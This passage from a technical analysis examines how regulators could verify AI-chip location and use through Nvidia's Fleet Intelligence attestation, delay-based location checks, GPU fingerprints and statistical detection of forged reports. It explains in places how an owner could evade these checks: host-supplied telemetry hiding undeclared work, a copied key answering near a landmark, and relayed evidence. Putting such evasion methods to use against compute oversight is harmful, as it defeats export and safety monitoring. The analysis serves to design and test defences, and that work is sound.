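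The agent uses account credentials to prove that it may send data. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that the owner gives the agent an enrollment token, which the agent exchanges for a second token that it uses to export data. These tokens show which customer's account the data belongs to, and neither comes from the GPU's key.

Firmware evidence takes a different path:

1. The agent obtains a nonce from Nvidia and requests evidence from the GPU.
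2. The GPU signs its firmware measurements with a key on the chip.
3. The evidence goes over a secure channel to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), Nvidia's verifier.
4. NRAS checks the signature, certificate and nonce. It also compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.
5. NRAS returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, which displays it on the dashboard.

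This path exists only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence also accepts older generations, including the widely used Hopper chips, but without attestation. Someone monitoring a Hopper fleet would therefore receive nothing signed by the chips, and a forger would have no GPU key to steal.

### What the signature covers

The agent's code documentation, *attestation* (2026), describes version 1.2.1 and lists the parts of each evidence record: the GPU's architecture, its certificate, the driver and vBIOS versions, the nonce, a further version number and the evidence itself. The record has no field for power, temperature, utilization or the host's identity.

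The agent puts this record into a larger health report. According to *collector* (2026), that report has separate fields for the machine's ID, the time, machine information, metrics, events and attestation data. Including the other fields in the same report doesn't extend the GPU's signature to them.

The result NRAS returns has the same limits. NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information* lists a device identifier, the hardware model, the vBIOS version, the outcome of each check and the certificate's status. Nothing in the result describes the server or what the GPU has been doing.

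Fleet Intelligence appears to take even the driver version from the host, without checking it against a signed measurement. The result mentions a reference file for the vBIOS but none for the driver, whereas Intel's sample result for two Blackwell chips shows checks of both. Intel's service attests GPUs in confidential computing mode, while NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* says that Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies to systems outside that mode.

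Nvidia has updated the agent since version 1.2.1. NVIDIA's *Releases* shows that version 1.3.0 added new calls for sending inventory and attestation data. It does not mention chip-signed telemetry, and neither do the service's release notes, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, which run to version 1.9, so the division between signed evidence and host telemetry has probably stayed the same.

The signature also doesn't tie the GPU to the server that delivers the evidence, so a server could relay evidence from a GPU in another machine, as in TEE.fail's borrowed GPU attestation.

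Confidential computing offers a partial remedy. Intel can attest a protected virtual machine and its GPUs in one procedure. If the agent ran inside that virtual machine, a verifier could check that the owner had not modified the agent. But that check would depend on the CPU's key, which TEE.fail extracted, and the agent would still receive its readings through other software.

Nvidia could also connect the telemetry to the signature by including a hash of the day's readings in the number the GPU signs. Changing the readings afterward would then invalidate the signature. But the host would still supply the readings, so a false power figure would also get a valid signature. The signature could authenticate the GPU's power use only if the GPU measured and signed it itself.

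### One Blackwell chip over one day

According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent by default sends health data every minute, inventory every hour and attestation every 24 hours. Each day it therefore sends 1,440 sets of health data, 24 inventories and one attestation, and only the attestation contains anything the chip signed.

Different fields would require different kinds of access to falsify:

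| Field | Who supplies it | What a false value requires | What might look wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware measurements | GPU | GPU key and control of the host | They differ from the reference values |
| Device identifier in the attestation result | GPU's evidence or certificate | GPU key and control of the host | One device appears on two servers |
| Certificate status | Nvidia | Neither would be enough | Nvidia has revoked the certificate |
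| GPU serial number and model | Host | Control of the host | They don't fit the attested device |
| Driver version | Apparently the host | Control of the host | The version doesn't suit the GPU |
| Power, temperature and utilization | Host | Control of the host | Heavy work uses hardly any power |
| Errors and events | Host | Control of the host | The chip never has a fault |
| Server name and ID | Host | Control of the host | A familiar GPU appears under a new server |
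| IP address | Network connection | Control of the connection | The server seems to change country |
| Time of arrival | Nvidia's clock | Neither would be enough | Reports are late or missing |

The first two rows require both because a thief with only the GPU key could sign evidence but would lack the credentials to submit it in the server's name. The owner already has those credentials and needs only the key.

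Suppose the chip passes its integrity check at 9 a.m. and spends the next 14 hours on a declared job, drawing 900 watts. It then works on an undeclared job for 10 hours at the same power, while the host reports that the chip is idle and drawing 100 watts. At 9 a.m. the next day, the chip correctly passes its integrity check again, because nobody has changed the firmware. The owner has hidden 10 hours of work without stealing a key, so better key protection would not have prevented it.

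If the owner moves the GPU to another building, the server can keep sending plausible telemetry, but the next attestation needs an answer from the missing GPU. Without the GPU's key, the check fails unless the owner relays the nonce to the GPU in its new location or gets an answer from another GPU. With a stolen key, the server can produce the right answer itself, under the right identifier, wherever the GPU is.

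A signed energy counter would help with the first case. The chip used 900 watts for 24 hours, or 21.6 kilowatt-hours, but the host's readings total only 13.6, with 12.6 for the declared job and 1 for the supposedly idle hours. If the GPU signed a running total of its energy use each morning, comparing it with the host's readings would reveal the missing 8 kilowatt-hours. But anyone with the key could sign a false total. Signing more of the report would make it harder for an owner to lie without the key, but would also give that owner more reason to steal it.

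### Inconsistencies the service could notice

Nvidia receives some facts both from the host and through attestation, and comparing the two can catch mistakes or crude forgeries. The host and the attestation result both include a vBIOS version for each GPU. The host also reports a GPU model and the number of GPUs, while NRAS returns a separate result for each GPU that supplied evidence. A server that claimed eight GPUs but produced evidence from seven would be worth investigating.

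The chip signs nothing that a monitor could compare telemetry with, so the monitor can only check whether the readings are plausible. A chip that is 95% busy should not draw only 100 watts, and its temperature should rise when it starts a heavy job. These checks would catch a careless forger, but an owner could evade them by replaying readings from a day when the chip really was idle, unless the monitor had an independent measurement to check the readings against.

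Mismatches can also have innocent causes. Version 1.3 of the service fixed a bug that showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. Before the fix, a monitor that treated every duplicate as evidence of cloning would have accused honest owners.

Newer versions of the service have a second source of data inside the server, the baseboard management controller. Administrators use this small separate computer to manage the server even when its operating system is down. NVIDIA's *Go SDK* can retrieve an inventory from it that includes the status of processors, expansion devices and firmware. If an intruder controlled only the operating system, the controller's data might contradict the agent's, but an owner who wanted to deceive a monitor would normally control both the operating system and the controller.

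### Identifying chips and revoking their keys

In Nvidia's service, the attestation result contains a GPU's device identifier, and the inventory contains a serial number and a separate GPU identifier read by host software. A monitor should use the device identifier as the chip's main identity, because changing it would require another GPU's key or a relay. Nvidia made the chips, so it could presumably check whether a reported serial number belongs with a given device identifier, but its documentation does not describe that check.

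The server's own identity is easier to change. According to NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice, the agent normally gets the server's identifier from the machine's system information, and otherwise tries to read it from a file. That identifier is adequate for keeping an inventory, but it does not show that two days of reports came from the same physical server.

The attestation result gives the certificate's expiry date, its current status and, if Nvidia has revoked it, the reason. It also records whether Nvidia's response about the certificate matched a fresh nonce. These results cover the customer's own machines, so an outsider could not use them to learn how many GPU keys Nvidia has revoked in total.

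This arrangement avoids one of the problems with Intel's DCAP. Because Nvidia runs the verifier, the owner of the machines doesn't supply the revocation data, and so can't choose a copy from before a stolen key was revoked. If Nvidia learned of a theft and revoked the GPU's key, the chip should fail its next check, which would come within a day under the default schedule.

### What Nvidia's signature on a report adds

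Fleet Intelligence customers can also download a list of machines, which Nvidia signs with its own key, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*. The list includes GPU serial numbers, integrity results and locations.

If an owner gave this file to a regulator, the signature would show that Nvidia's service had issued it and that nobody had edited it since. The owner couldn't delete a row or change a failed check to a passed one without invalidating the signature. But Nvidia signs the data as its service received it, so if the host had sent a false serial number, the signed file would contain it too.

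The file also lists only enrolled machines. A thousand chips that never ran the agent would be missing from it, and the signature would still be valid. A regulator would need a separate count, perhaps from sales records or inspections, to know how many machines should be listed.

### Location

Press coverage of the announcement in December 2025 focused on location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, also citing Reuters, said Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately but not yet released it.

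The service that Nvidia later released shows each server's city, country and coordinates. Its documentation doesn't explain how Nvidia obtains them, and the company's post on general availability doesn't mention location verification. The location may come from the server's public IP address, which appears in the same record. The signed evidence contains no location, so a monitor should not treat the coordinates as attested by the GPU.

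Owners can also group machines into "compute zones", which usually correspond to data centers or regions. The agent has managed these groups since version 1.4.1, so the zone is another label that comes from the host.

The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* suggested that location detection could deter smuggling, but only where owners choose to install the software. A smuggler could leave it off. The software might be more useful to honest owners whose chips are stolen or resold, since a GPU that appeared under a new account would still have the same device identifier.

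### Alarms for faults

The alarms suit an owner looking for broken equipment. The service can send a message about a hardware error, a security vulnerability or a server that has stopped reporting, and owners can set their own threshold for low utilization. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the owner can also mute a type of alert across the whole fleet. Muting helps when a known fault produces hundreds of messages, but a monitor who suspects the owner could not let the owner decide which alerts to mute.

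The dashboard also shows when each machine last checked in and charts how many machines were online over the past 10 days. An owner can set the service to automatically remove machines that have been offline for a chosen period. Nvidia records these removals, and the machines still appear in inventory reports. A monitor could use those records to find chips that disappeared, but the service stores data for only 365 days by default, and the owner can change that period.

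A failed integrity check is stronger evidence, but it can have several causes. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists tampering, malformed reports, and firmware or driver versions that have no reference values. Fleet Intelligence has separate statuses for checks that are pending, unsupported or unknown. An owner who wants a working fleet will try to fix the problem, but a deceptive one could use the innocent explanations to delay an inspection.

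The monitor should read the detailed result as well as the one-word status. In the sample response that Nvidia publishes for developers, the integrity status is "Verified", but the detailed result shows that attestation failed because the nonce did not match. A program that read only the status would have accepted this response. The sample is probably placeholder text and not a record of a real failure, since it also gives two different GPU models for the same machine.

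Control of the schedule may be the most important thing to change. The agent starts the attestations and varies their timing slightly, but *attestation* explains that this is to stop many machines from contacting Nvidia at once. The owner can see when checks happen and can turn them off. Customers can already request a check on demand, and the agent allows scheduled checks as often as every five minutes. If a monitor could choose when to order checks, it would be harder for an owner to return a missing chip just for its daily check, though an owner with the chip's key would not need to return it.

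## Location checks and hardware fingerprints: evidence beyond the key

An owner who moves a chip to another country can lie about where it is, but can't make its replies travel faster than light. Delay-based location checks rely on this limit. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. The sooner the reply arrives, the closer the sender must be.

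### From reply time to distance

In optical fiber, light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds came from no farther away than

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 kilometers

A 10-millisecond round trip means the sender is at most about 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because congestion, indirect cables and signing use some of the time. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the sender must be where all the circles overlap.

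Nearby landmarks make these circles much smaller. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed connections between a rented machine in Sofia and 30 landmarks around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. For a machine with an Nvidia B200, they used 169 devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. They discarded one device because its time was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine had to be within 79 km of it.

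*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank IAPS, says that GPS can be accurate to a few meters but that faking its signals costs about $200. It estimates that delay-based checks would be accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. That is often enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

An owner can also interfere with the timing. Slowing the replies enlarges the circles in which the chip could be, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a regulator could assume the worst about any chip whose replies don't rule out a forbidden place. Faster replies are more worrying because they can make a chip look closer than it is. Some systems convert times into distances using typical internet speeds, which an owner can beat by renting a private fiber line. Using the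 physical limit is safer, but the limit of two-thirds the speed of light applies only to ordinary fiber. Radio signals travel at almost the full speed of light, so a cautious monitor would read a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 1,500 km.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that location checks would cost under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. It reports that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100. The checks work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they would miss a diversion during shipping.

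The Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms for exported AI chips and let it choose among delay-based checks, on-site audits and other methods.

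### The check locates the key

A fast reply shows that something near the landmark can sign with the chip's key. Suppose a data center is 50 km from a landmark. The owner copies a chip's key onto an ordinary computer there and ships the chip 3,000 km away. The computer can still answer in well under a millisecond, so the check passes. Adding landmarks would only locate the computer more precisely. The same computer could also answer for a thousand missing chips if it held their keys.

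| Situation | What signs the reply | What the landmark near the declared site measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip is where it should be | The chip | A normal delay |
| The owner moves the chip 3,000 km but has no copy of the key | The chip, through a relay | About 30 milliseconds too long |
| The owner moves the chip and leaves a copy of the key behind | A computer at the old site | A normal delay |
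| An outside thief uses a copied key 3,000 km away | The thief's computer | About 30 milliseconds too long |

A location check is useful against relays and against thieves who are far from the real chip. It also gives the monitor another impossible change to look for, such as responses signed with the same key coming from near Tokyo and near Frankfurt within the same minute. But it does little against an owner who has the key and controls the declared site.

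Researchers who propose these checks recognize the problem. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who loads a chip's key onto another chip elsewhere, and conclude that the method needs keys that owners cannot read. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. For treaties, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would settle for chips that show signs of tampering. A state might still extract a key, but an inspector could see that somebody had opened the chip.

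A monitor worried about stolen keys should do the timing itself rather than rely on the chip to do it. In one design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the chip times a landmark's reply and then signs a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area". This protects the owner's privacy, because the landmark need not learn which chip contacted it. But a forger with the key could sign the same statement from anywhere, without placing a computer near the landmark.

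### Identifying a chip by its hardware

Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never uniform. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using these differences to identify a chip during a location check, so that a stolen key alone would not be enough to pass.

Tee and Happel's program sets up a race between a GPU's many processing units. One thread in each unit reads a shared counter and increases it by one, and the number it reads is its place in the race. Small hardware differences affect the order, so after many rounds the list of places forms a fingerprint of that GPU. To compare two fingerprints, they add up the absolute differences between the entries. If three units finish in places 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 1, 3 and 2 in another, the distance is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

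If a chip's fingerprint never changed, the owner could record it once and keep sending the recording. The program therefore takes a number, called a seed, that determines which threads race and how long each waits before starting, so different seeds produce different fingerprints. Before a chip is sold, the monitor would record its answers to many seeds. In each later check, the monitor would send one of those seeds that it had not used in an earlier check.

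This is ordinary software, so it could run on chips already in use. The study tested H200s, which belong to the Hopper generation. Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips, so the monitor would need another way to be sure it was recording the right chip's answers.

### What "up to 100%" covers

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They then looked for the registered fingerprint closest to each check.

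With a single run, the method picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time. With the better match from two runs, it was right every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). The "up to 100%" figure comes from these paired runs on 24 GPUs.

This is a good result for a first test, but a monitor would face a harder problem. The test matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 known GPUs, and the right one was always among them. A monitor also has to reject unregistered GPUs and artificial answers, for which even the closest match would be wrong. It would need to set a limit on how far a fingerprint can be from its closest match, and Tee and Happel don't report how often such a limit would admit an impostor or reject the real chip. They say that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot.

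Small error rates also produce many false alarms across a large fleet. If 1.2% of single-run checks failed on honest chips, a monitor checking 10,000 chips once a day would get 120 false alarms a day. Paired runs should reduce that number, but the confidence interval still allows a 1.5% error rate, or 150 false alarms a day.

The 24 GPUs also form only 276 pairs, whereas 10,000 GPUs form about 50 million. Some of those pairs could be much more alike than any in the study, and an owner with a large fleet could search for a chip that passes as another. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they need to test more GPUs and seeds, and they expect larger fleets to require more fingerprints per chip.

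### A three-second answer and a millisecond check

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a small percentage change in running time would cause a large error in measuring distance. In a location check, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. If the program's running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty would be 2,900 km. An owner could use that margin to send the seed to the real chip in another country and return its genuine answer.

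Tee and Happel recognize that an inconsistent running time would hide a move, and that an owner might also gain time by improving the program or running the GPU faster than normal. To keep the uncertainty below 100 km, the monitor would have to know the fastest possible running time to within about one part in 2,900. They measured how well the program identifies GPUs, but didn't combine it with a working location check.

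Alpay and Alpay collected both kinds of evidence. They measured how long each processing unit took to reach different parts of the GPU's memory, then put that fingerprint and the network timings into one certificate protected by hashes. Their claim that the fingerprint prevents a relay, because a stand-in GPU would have a different one, seems too strong. In the B200 test, the RIPE Atlas devices timed an open network port on the rented machine, not an answer computed by the GPU. Hashing the two results together shows that nobody changed them afterward, but the host could still answer the timing requests locally while a GPU elsewhere ran the fingerprint program.

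Even a perfect fingerprint would not reveal undeclared work, because an owner could pause the work for three seconds while the chip answered.

### Heat, age and new drivers

The method could fail if a change in temperature makes a genuine chip look like a different one. Tee and Happel say they have not established whether fingerprints stay the same across a range of temperatures, after transport or a restart, or over a GPU's working life. They suggest modeling the changes or recording fingerprints under several conditions. Either would help honest owners, but accepting a wider range of fingerprints for each chip could also make it easier to imitate.

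Some evidence suggests that fingerprints are stable over a few hours. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and took a fingerprint about once a minute. Every later fingerprint had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. But the median temperature was 62°C, and six hours under steady load is little evidence of how stable the fingerprint would be after a cold start or five years of wear.

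Alpay and Alpay's 100% accuracy figure is also weaker than it sounds, because it comes from comparing an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, two products with different numbers of processing units. They leave the harder task of telling identical models apart to earlier work, such as *DRAWNAPART* (2022), which distinguished devices of the same model through a web browser by measuring small differences in speed between the parts of their GPUs.

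Tee and Happel's list of open questions omits driver updates, which could matter just as much. An update that changed how the GPU schedules threads might alter every fingerprint in a fleet at once. The monitor would then have to register the chips again, this time in the owner's building, and a dishonest owner could register a substitute. The monitor could reduce this risk by testing each driver on its own GPUs first and asking for new fingerprints only when the old ones no longer worked.

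### Could a computer imitate the fingerprint?

The method is secure only if nobody can calculate the right answer in time without the chip. Tee and Happel call this a difficult condition and concede they have not shown that it holds. An owner, who may have the chip for years, can run the program on it with millions of seeds and could then train a model to predict the answers to new seeds. Tee and Happel published their code, which helps other researchers look for weaknesses but also gives a forger the exact program to imitate.

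One proposal is to develop many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had learned to imitate one might still fail the next. The monitor would have to run all of them on every chip before sale, to record answers for later comparison, and keep each program secret until it was used.

Registration could also take a long time. Each seed takes about 23 seconds to register with eight runs. Daily checks for five years, each with a new seed, would require 1,825 seeds and almost 12 hours of registration per chip. Hourly checks would require 43,800 seeds and almost 12 days.

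The stored answers would need protection too, because anyone who stole the monitor's fingerprint records could answer for every chip in them. Ordinary signatures avoid this risk because a verifier keeps only public keys, which are useless to a forger.

### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Slight imbalances make most cells settle the same way every time. The chip uses stored correction data to fix the few that change, and can then derive a secret key from the result.

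The advantage is that the chip doesn't have to store the key. Someone who took apart a switched-off chip would not find the key in its memory, and the factory would not have to copy one in. Making a second chip with the same imbalances should be practically impossible.

The circuit in a physical unclonable function (PUF) is hard to copy, but the key it produces is a number that can be copied like any other. The chip must reconstruct the same number every time it signs, or the signature won't match the chip's certificate. An attacker who reads the key while the chip is using it no longer needs the PUF. A PUF would probably not have stopped the TEE.fail attack, which could obtain an attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

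A PUF that derives a key therefore solves a different problem from Tee and Happel's fingerprint. In their method, each check needs a new answer because an answer works only for one seed, so an exposed answer is less useful to an attacker than a PUF key, which would work for later checks like any other stolen key. To protect that key in use, the chip would have to derive it and sign with it inside a circuit that an attacker could not observe. NVIDIA says the signing key in its Blackwell GPUs is already never exposed to software, so adding a PUF would mainly make the key harder to find when the chip is switched off.

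## How long forged reports would go unnoticed

In almost every known case, the people who stole the attestation keys also announced the theft, so verifiers did not have to detect it themselves.

| Case | Who revealed it | Did reporting patterns help? | How long revocation took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreshadow, 2018 | The researchers | No | Unknown, but a stolen key could have worked for at least seven months |
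| SGAxe and its bot, 2020 | The researchers | No | About a month after publication |
| ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | The researchers | No | 112 days after publication for some machines, until January 2023 for popular servers |
| PowerDVD, 2022 | The researchers | No | No end in sight, because PowerDVD accepted out-of-date machines |
| WireTap, 2025 | The researchers | No | Unknown |
| TEE.fail and its bot, 2025 | The researchers | No | 12 days after publication |
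| Leaked Android keys | Google, security researchers and people who posted keys online | Sometimes | Usually several days after Google found the leak |

The column of "No" answers is weaker evidence against watching for patterns than it looks, because the researchers published before verifiers had much chance to spot any and had no reason to keep forging until somebody did. The table also leaves out any thieves who were never caught. Leaked phone keys are the only case with everyday users, and patterns did expose some of them. But those keys were circulating widely, which a data center owner's stolen keys would not be.

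### Noticing, revoking and refreshing

A verifier's exposure runs from the first forged report it accepts until it starts rejecting the stolen key. It has three parts:

exposure = time to notice + time to revoke + time to refresh

The time to notice is the detection delay. The time to revoke is how long the manufacturer then takes to publish the revocation, and the time to refresh is how long the verifier takes to download it.

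For the TEE.fail bot, the first part was zero and the second was 12 days. The third depended on the verifier, and could have been another 29 days for one that kept a 30-day copy of the revocation list. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes storing this data either on each machine or in one central cache that serves many. A central cache is easier to manage, but if it's out of date, every verifier that uses it will be late in detecting revoked keys.

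A verifier can sometimes act before the manufacturer does. Secret Network, a private blockchain, froze registrations in October 2022, 56 days before Intel began enforcing its fix for ÆPIC Leak. According to the dates in *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the network took 53 days to learn that the public flaw applied to it and another 3 days to respond. Its community had believed it was safe because its documentation required a type of server that the published attack hadn't covered, but in practice the network accepted other machines too.

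The freeze also shut out honest newcomers. From November 2, the developers readmitted processor types that were not vulnerable. They recognized these types by a group number in each attestation report, which identifies the processor's design and microcode version. Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, so the developers needed help from Intel and the researchers.

A monitor that discovers a forgery itself can likewise refuse the key at once, so the only delay is the time it takes to notice. Four kinds of evidence could shorten that time. The calculations below are illustrative and use invented fleets.

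### Two reports under one name

If the real chip and a forger both report under the same identity, a verifier that tracks identities can detect the conflict within one reporting interval, which is a day if reports are daily. This check requires no statistics and works however realistic the forged report is.

A check for duplicate reports needs a rule for innocent duplicates. A server that retries after a network error may send the same report twice, and Nvidia's service once showed duplicate serial numbers because of a bug. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for two reports with different contents that are both validly signed for the same nonce.

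If the two sets of reports go to different verifiers, the delay depends on how often the verifiers compare records. If they compare them monthly, forged reports could go unnoticed for a month, even if every chip reports hourly.

The signal vanishes in substitution, when the owner silences the real chip, so duplicate detection is mainly a defense against outside thieves.

### The gap while somebody takes the key

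Stealing a key may take a server offline. If a monitor checks at regular intervals and the outage starts at a random time, the probability that the server misses a check is the length of the outage divided by the time between checks, up to 100%. The first two rows below use the reported extraction times for TEE.fail and WireTap. The 4-hour figure is invented and allows for opening the server, fitting the device and reassembling it all.

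| Time offline | Daily check | Hourly check | Check every 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| 45 minutes | 3% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 17% | 100% | 100% |

A daily check would therefore probably miss the theft, but frequent heartbeats, short messages confirming that a device is still online, would almost certainly show a gap. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* describes several systems that use heartbeats this way. They assume that a physical attack takes a device offline for some minimum time, and they check at least that often.

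*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, a 2017 paper, describes a scheme in which each heartbeat is a new secret key for the whole network. A device needs the previous heartbeat to obtain the next, so one that misses a heartbeat can't rejoin by itself. This protects the network better than an alarm, because a key stolen while the device was absent is useless without the current heartbeat, even if nobody investigates.

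Both approaches depend on the attack causing an outage. The survey also describes non-intrusive attacks, which extract a key without interfering with the device's normal operation, and reports that few of the protocols address them. TEE.fail is only partly non-intrusive, because Chuang and colleagues took the key from a running server but first had to attach equipment. Treating the full 15 or 45 minutes as an outage may therefore overstate the chance of a missed check.

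Somebody may also take the key before the data center installs the processor, as Elod feared. The theft would then leave no gap in the monitor's records, however often it checked the chip afterward, because monitoring would not yet have begun.

### Ordinary failures make gaps too

A missed check-in is useful evidence only if chips that haven't been tampered with rarely miss one, and large AI clusters fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions it classifies, 119 came from host maintenance, kernel faults and system reboots, any of which might look much like the short outage needed to steal a key.

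At 100,000 GPUs, the reported rate is one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. The smaller job's rate would give only about 29 a day at that scale, assuming eight GPUs per server. In Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s on 63 servers had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. These clusters differ in hardware and in what their operators counted as a failure, so a monitor couldn't use one data center's published figures as the normal rate for another.

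Ordinary outages may also last longer than a theft. Lablup found a median downtime of 1.9 hours when software restarted the training job and 3.3 hours when people did. These figures measure how long training stopped. The server may have sent no reports for less time, or for days if it needed a new part.

As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 80 daily failures silences one server for 1.9 hours. About 8% of those outages would overlap a daily check, so the monitor would record about six missed checks a day, or 2,300 a year. A theft that silenced a server for 45 minutes would have a 3% chance of causing one more. Investigating all 2,300 would be expensive, and the theft probably wouldn't have caused any of them.

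Stealing many keys is easier to notice. If an owner spent 45 minutes taking keys from each of 1,000 servers, about 31 servers would miss a daily check. Five people could do this in around four weeks, according to the earlier estimate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. For 1,000 servers, that is 20 to 50 failures in the same month. If each failure caused one missed check, a month in the middle of that range would have about 35 missed checks without the theft and 66 with it. A monitor with a year of records from that data center would have a reasonable chance of noticing the increase, but one with only IBM's range for comparison might attribute it to an unusually high number of hardware failures.

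The monitor should also compare each server with its own history. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An unexplained gap is probably a fault if the server has already failed five times, but deserves more attention if the server has never failed.

### Adding up small differences

If the owner has taken the key without leaving a gap in the reports and the real chip sends none of its own, the monitor can still look for a change in the reports' contents. A hundred forged reports may all be slightly wrong in the same way, even if each one looks normal on its own.

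The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect this kind of change. For each new report x, it calculates how much more likely x would be if the reports were forged than if they were genuine, takes the logarithm and adds the result to a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(q₁(x) ÷ q₀(x)))

Here q₀(x) is the probability of the report if it is genuine and q₁(x) is the probability if it is forged. Reports that look forged push the total up, and reports that look genuine push it down. The total never goes below zero, so years of genuine reports don't offset forged ones that come later. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

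Suppose a chip's genuine daily temperature averages 62°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, and forged readings have the same spread but average 65°C. If both follow a bell curve, a reading of x adds (x − 62) ÷ 3 − 0.5 to the running total, which cannot fall below 0. Daily readings of 59, 65, 68, 62 and 68 give −1.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, so the total stays at 0 on the first day, then goes to 0.5, 2, 1.5 and 3. On average, forged readings raise the total by 0.5 a day, and genuine readings lower it by 0.5 unless it is already near 0.

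A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains. If γ is the average number of reports that the monitor wants between false alarms, a threshold of ln(γ) is high enough, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022). The average delay after the forgeries begin is then approximately

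delay = ln(γ) ÷ D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of forged from genuine reports. This is the average amount that a forged report adds to the total, so it measures how different the forgeries are. In the temperature example, D is 0.5. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to language models that start making things up, gives an intuitive reading of the formula: each observation supplies D units of evidence, and the detector needs ln(γ) units before it can stop.

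### One false alarm a year across 100,000 chips

Suppose a monitor runs this test separately on 100,000 chips that each report once a day, and can tolerate one false alarm a year across the whole fleet. Each chip's test may then give a false alarm only once in 100,000 years, or once in 36.5 million daily reports. The natural logarithm of 36.5 million is about 17.4.

| D | Error in the forged temperature | Average delay |
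| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3°C | 35 days |
| 0.05 | About 1°C | 348 days |
| 0 | None | No limit |

In the last row, forged reports follow the same pattern as genuine ones, so the test can't distinguish them. It would raise an alarm about that chip only by chance, once every 100,000 years on average.

Strict limits on false alarms delay detection only slightly. Allowing one false alarm every ten years instead of every year raises ln(γ) by 2.3, which adds less than five days at D = 0.5. The quality of the forgery affects the delay far more. Reducing its temperature error from 3°C to 1°C adds over 300 days.

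The time taken to notice forged reports matters more than how fast the manufacturer responds. If revocation in the 348-day case took 12 days, as it took Intel for the TEE.fail bot, and an old revocation list took another 29 days to be refreshed, the total exposure would be 389 days. Noticing accounts for almost 90% of that, so even instant revocation and refreshing would leave 348 days of exposure.

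These delays are also optimistic, because the formula describes the best possible test, in which the monitor knows in advance what forged reports look like. A real monitor would have to guess, or watch for several kinds of error at once, and would usually need longer. The monitor also needs genuine reports from before the forgery began. If the owner had forged a chip's reports since enrollment, their history would contain no change to detect, and the monitor could only compare the chip with others of the same model.

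### A forger who knows about the test

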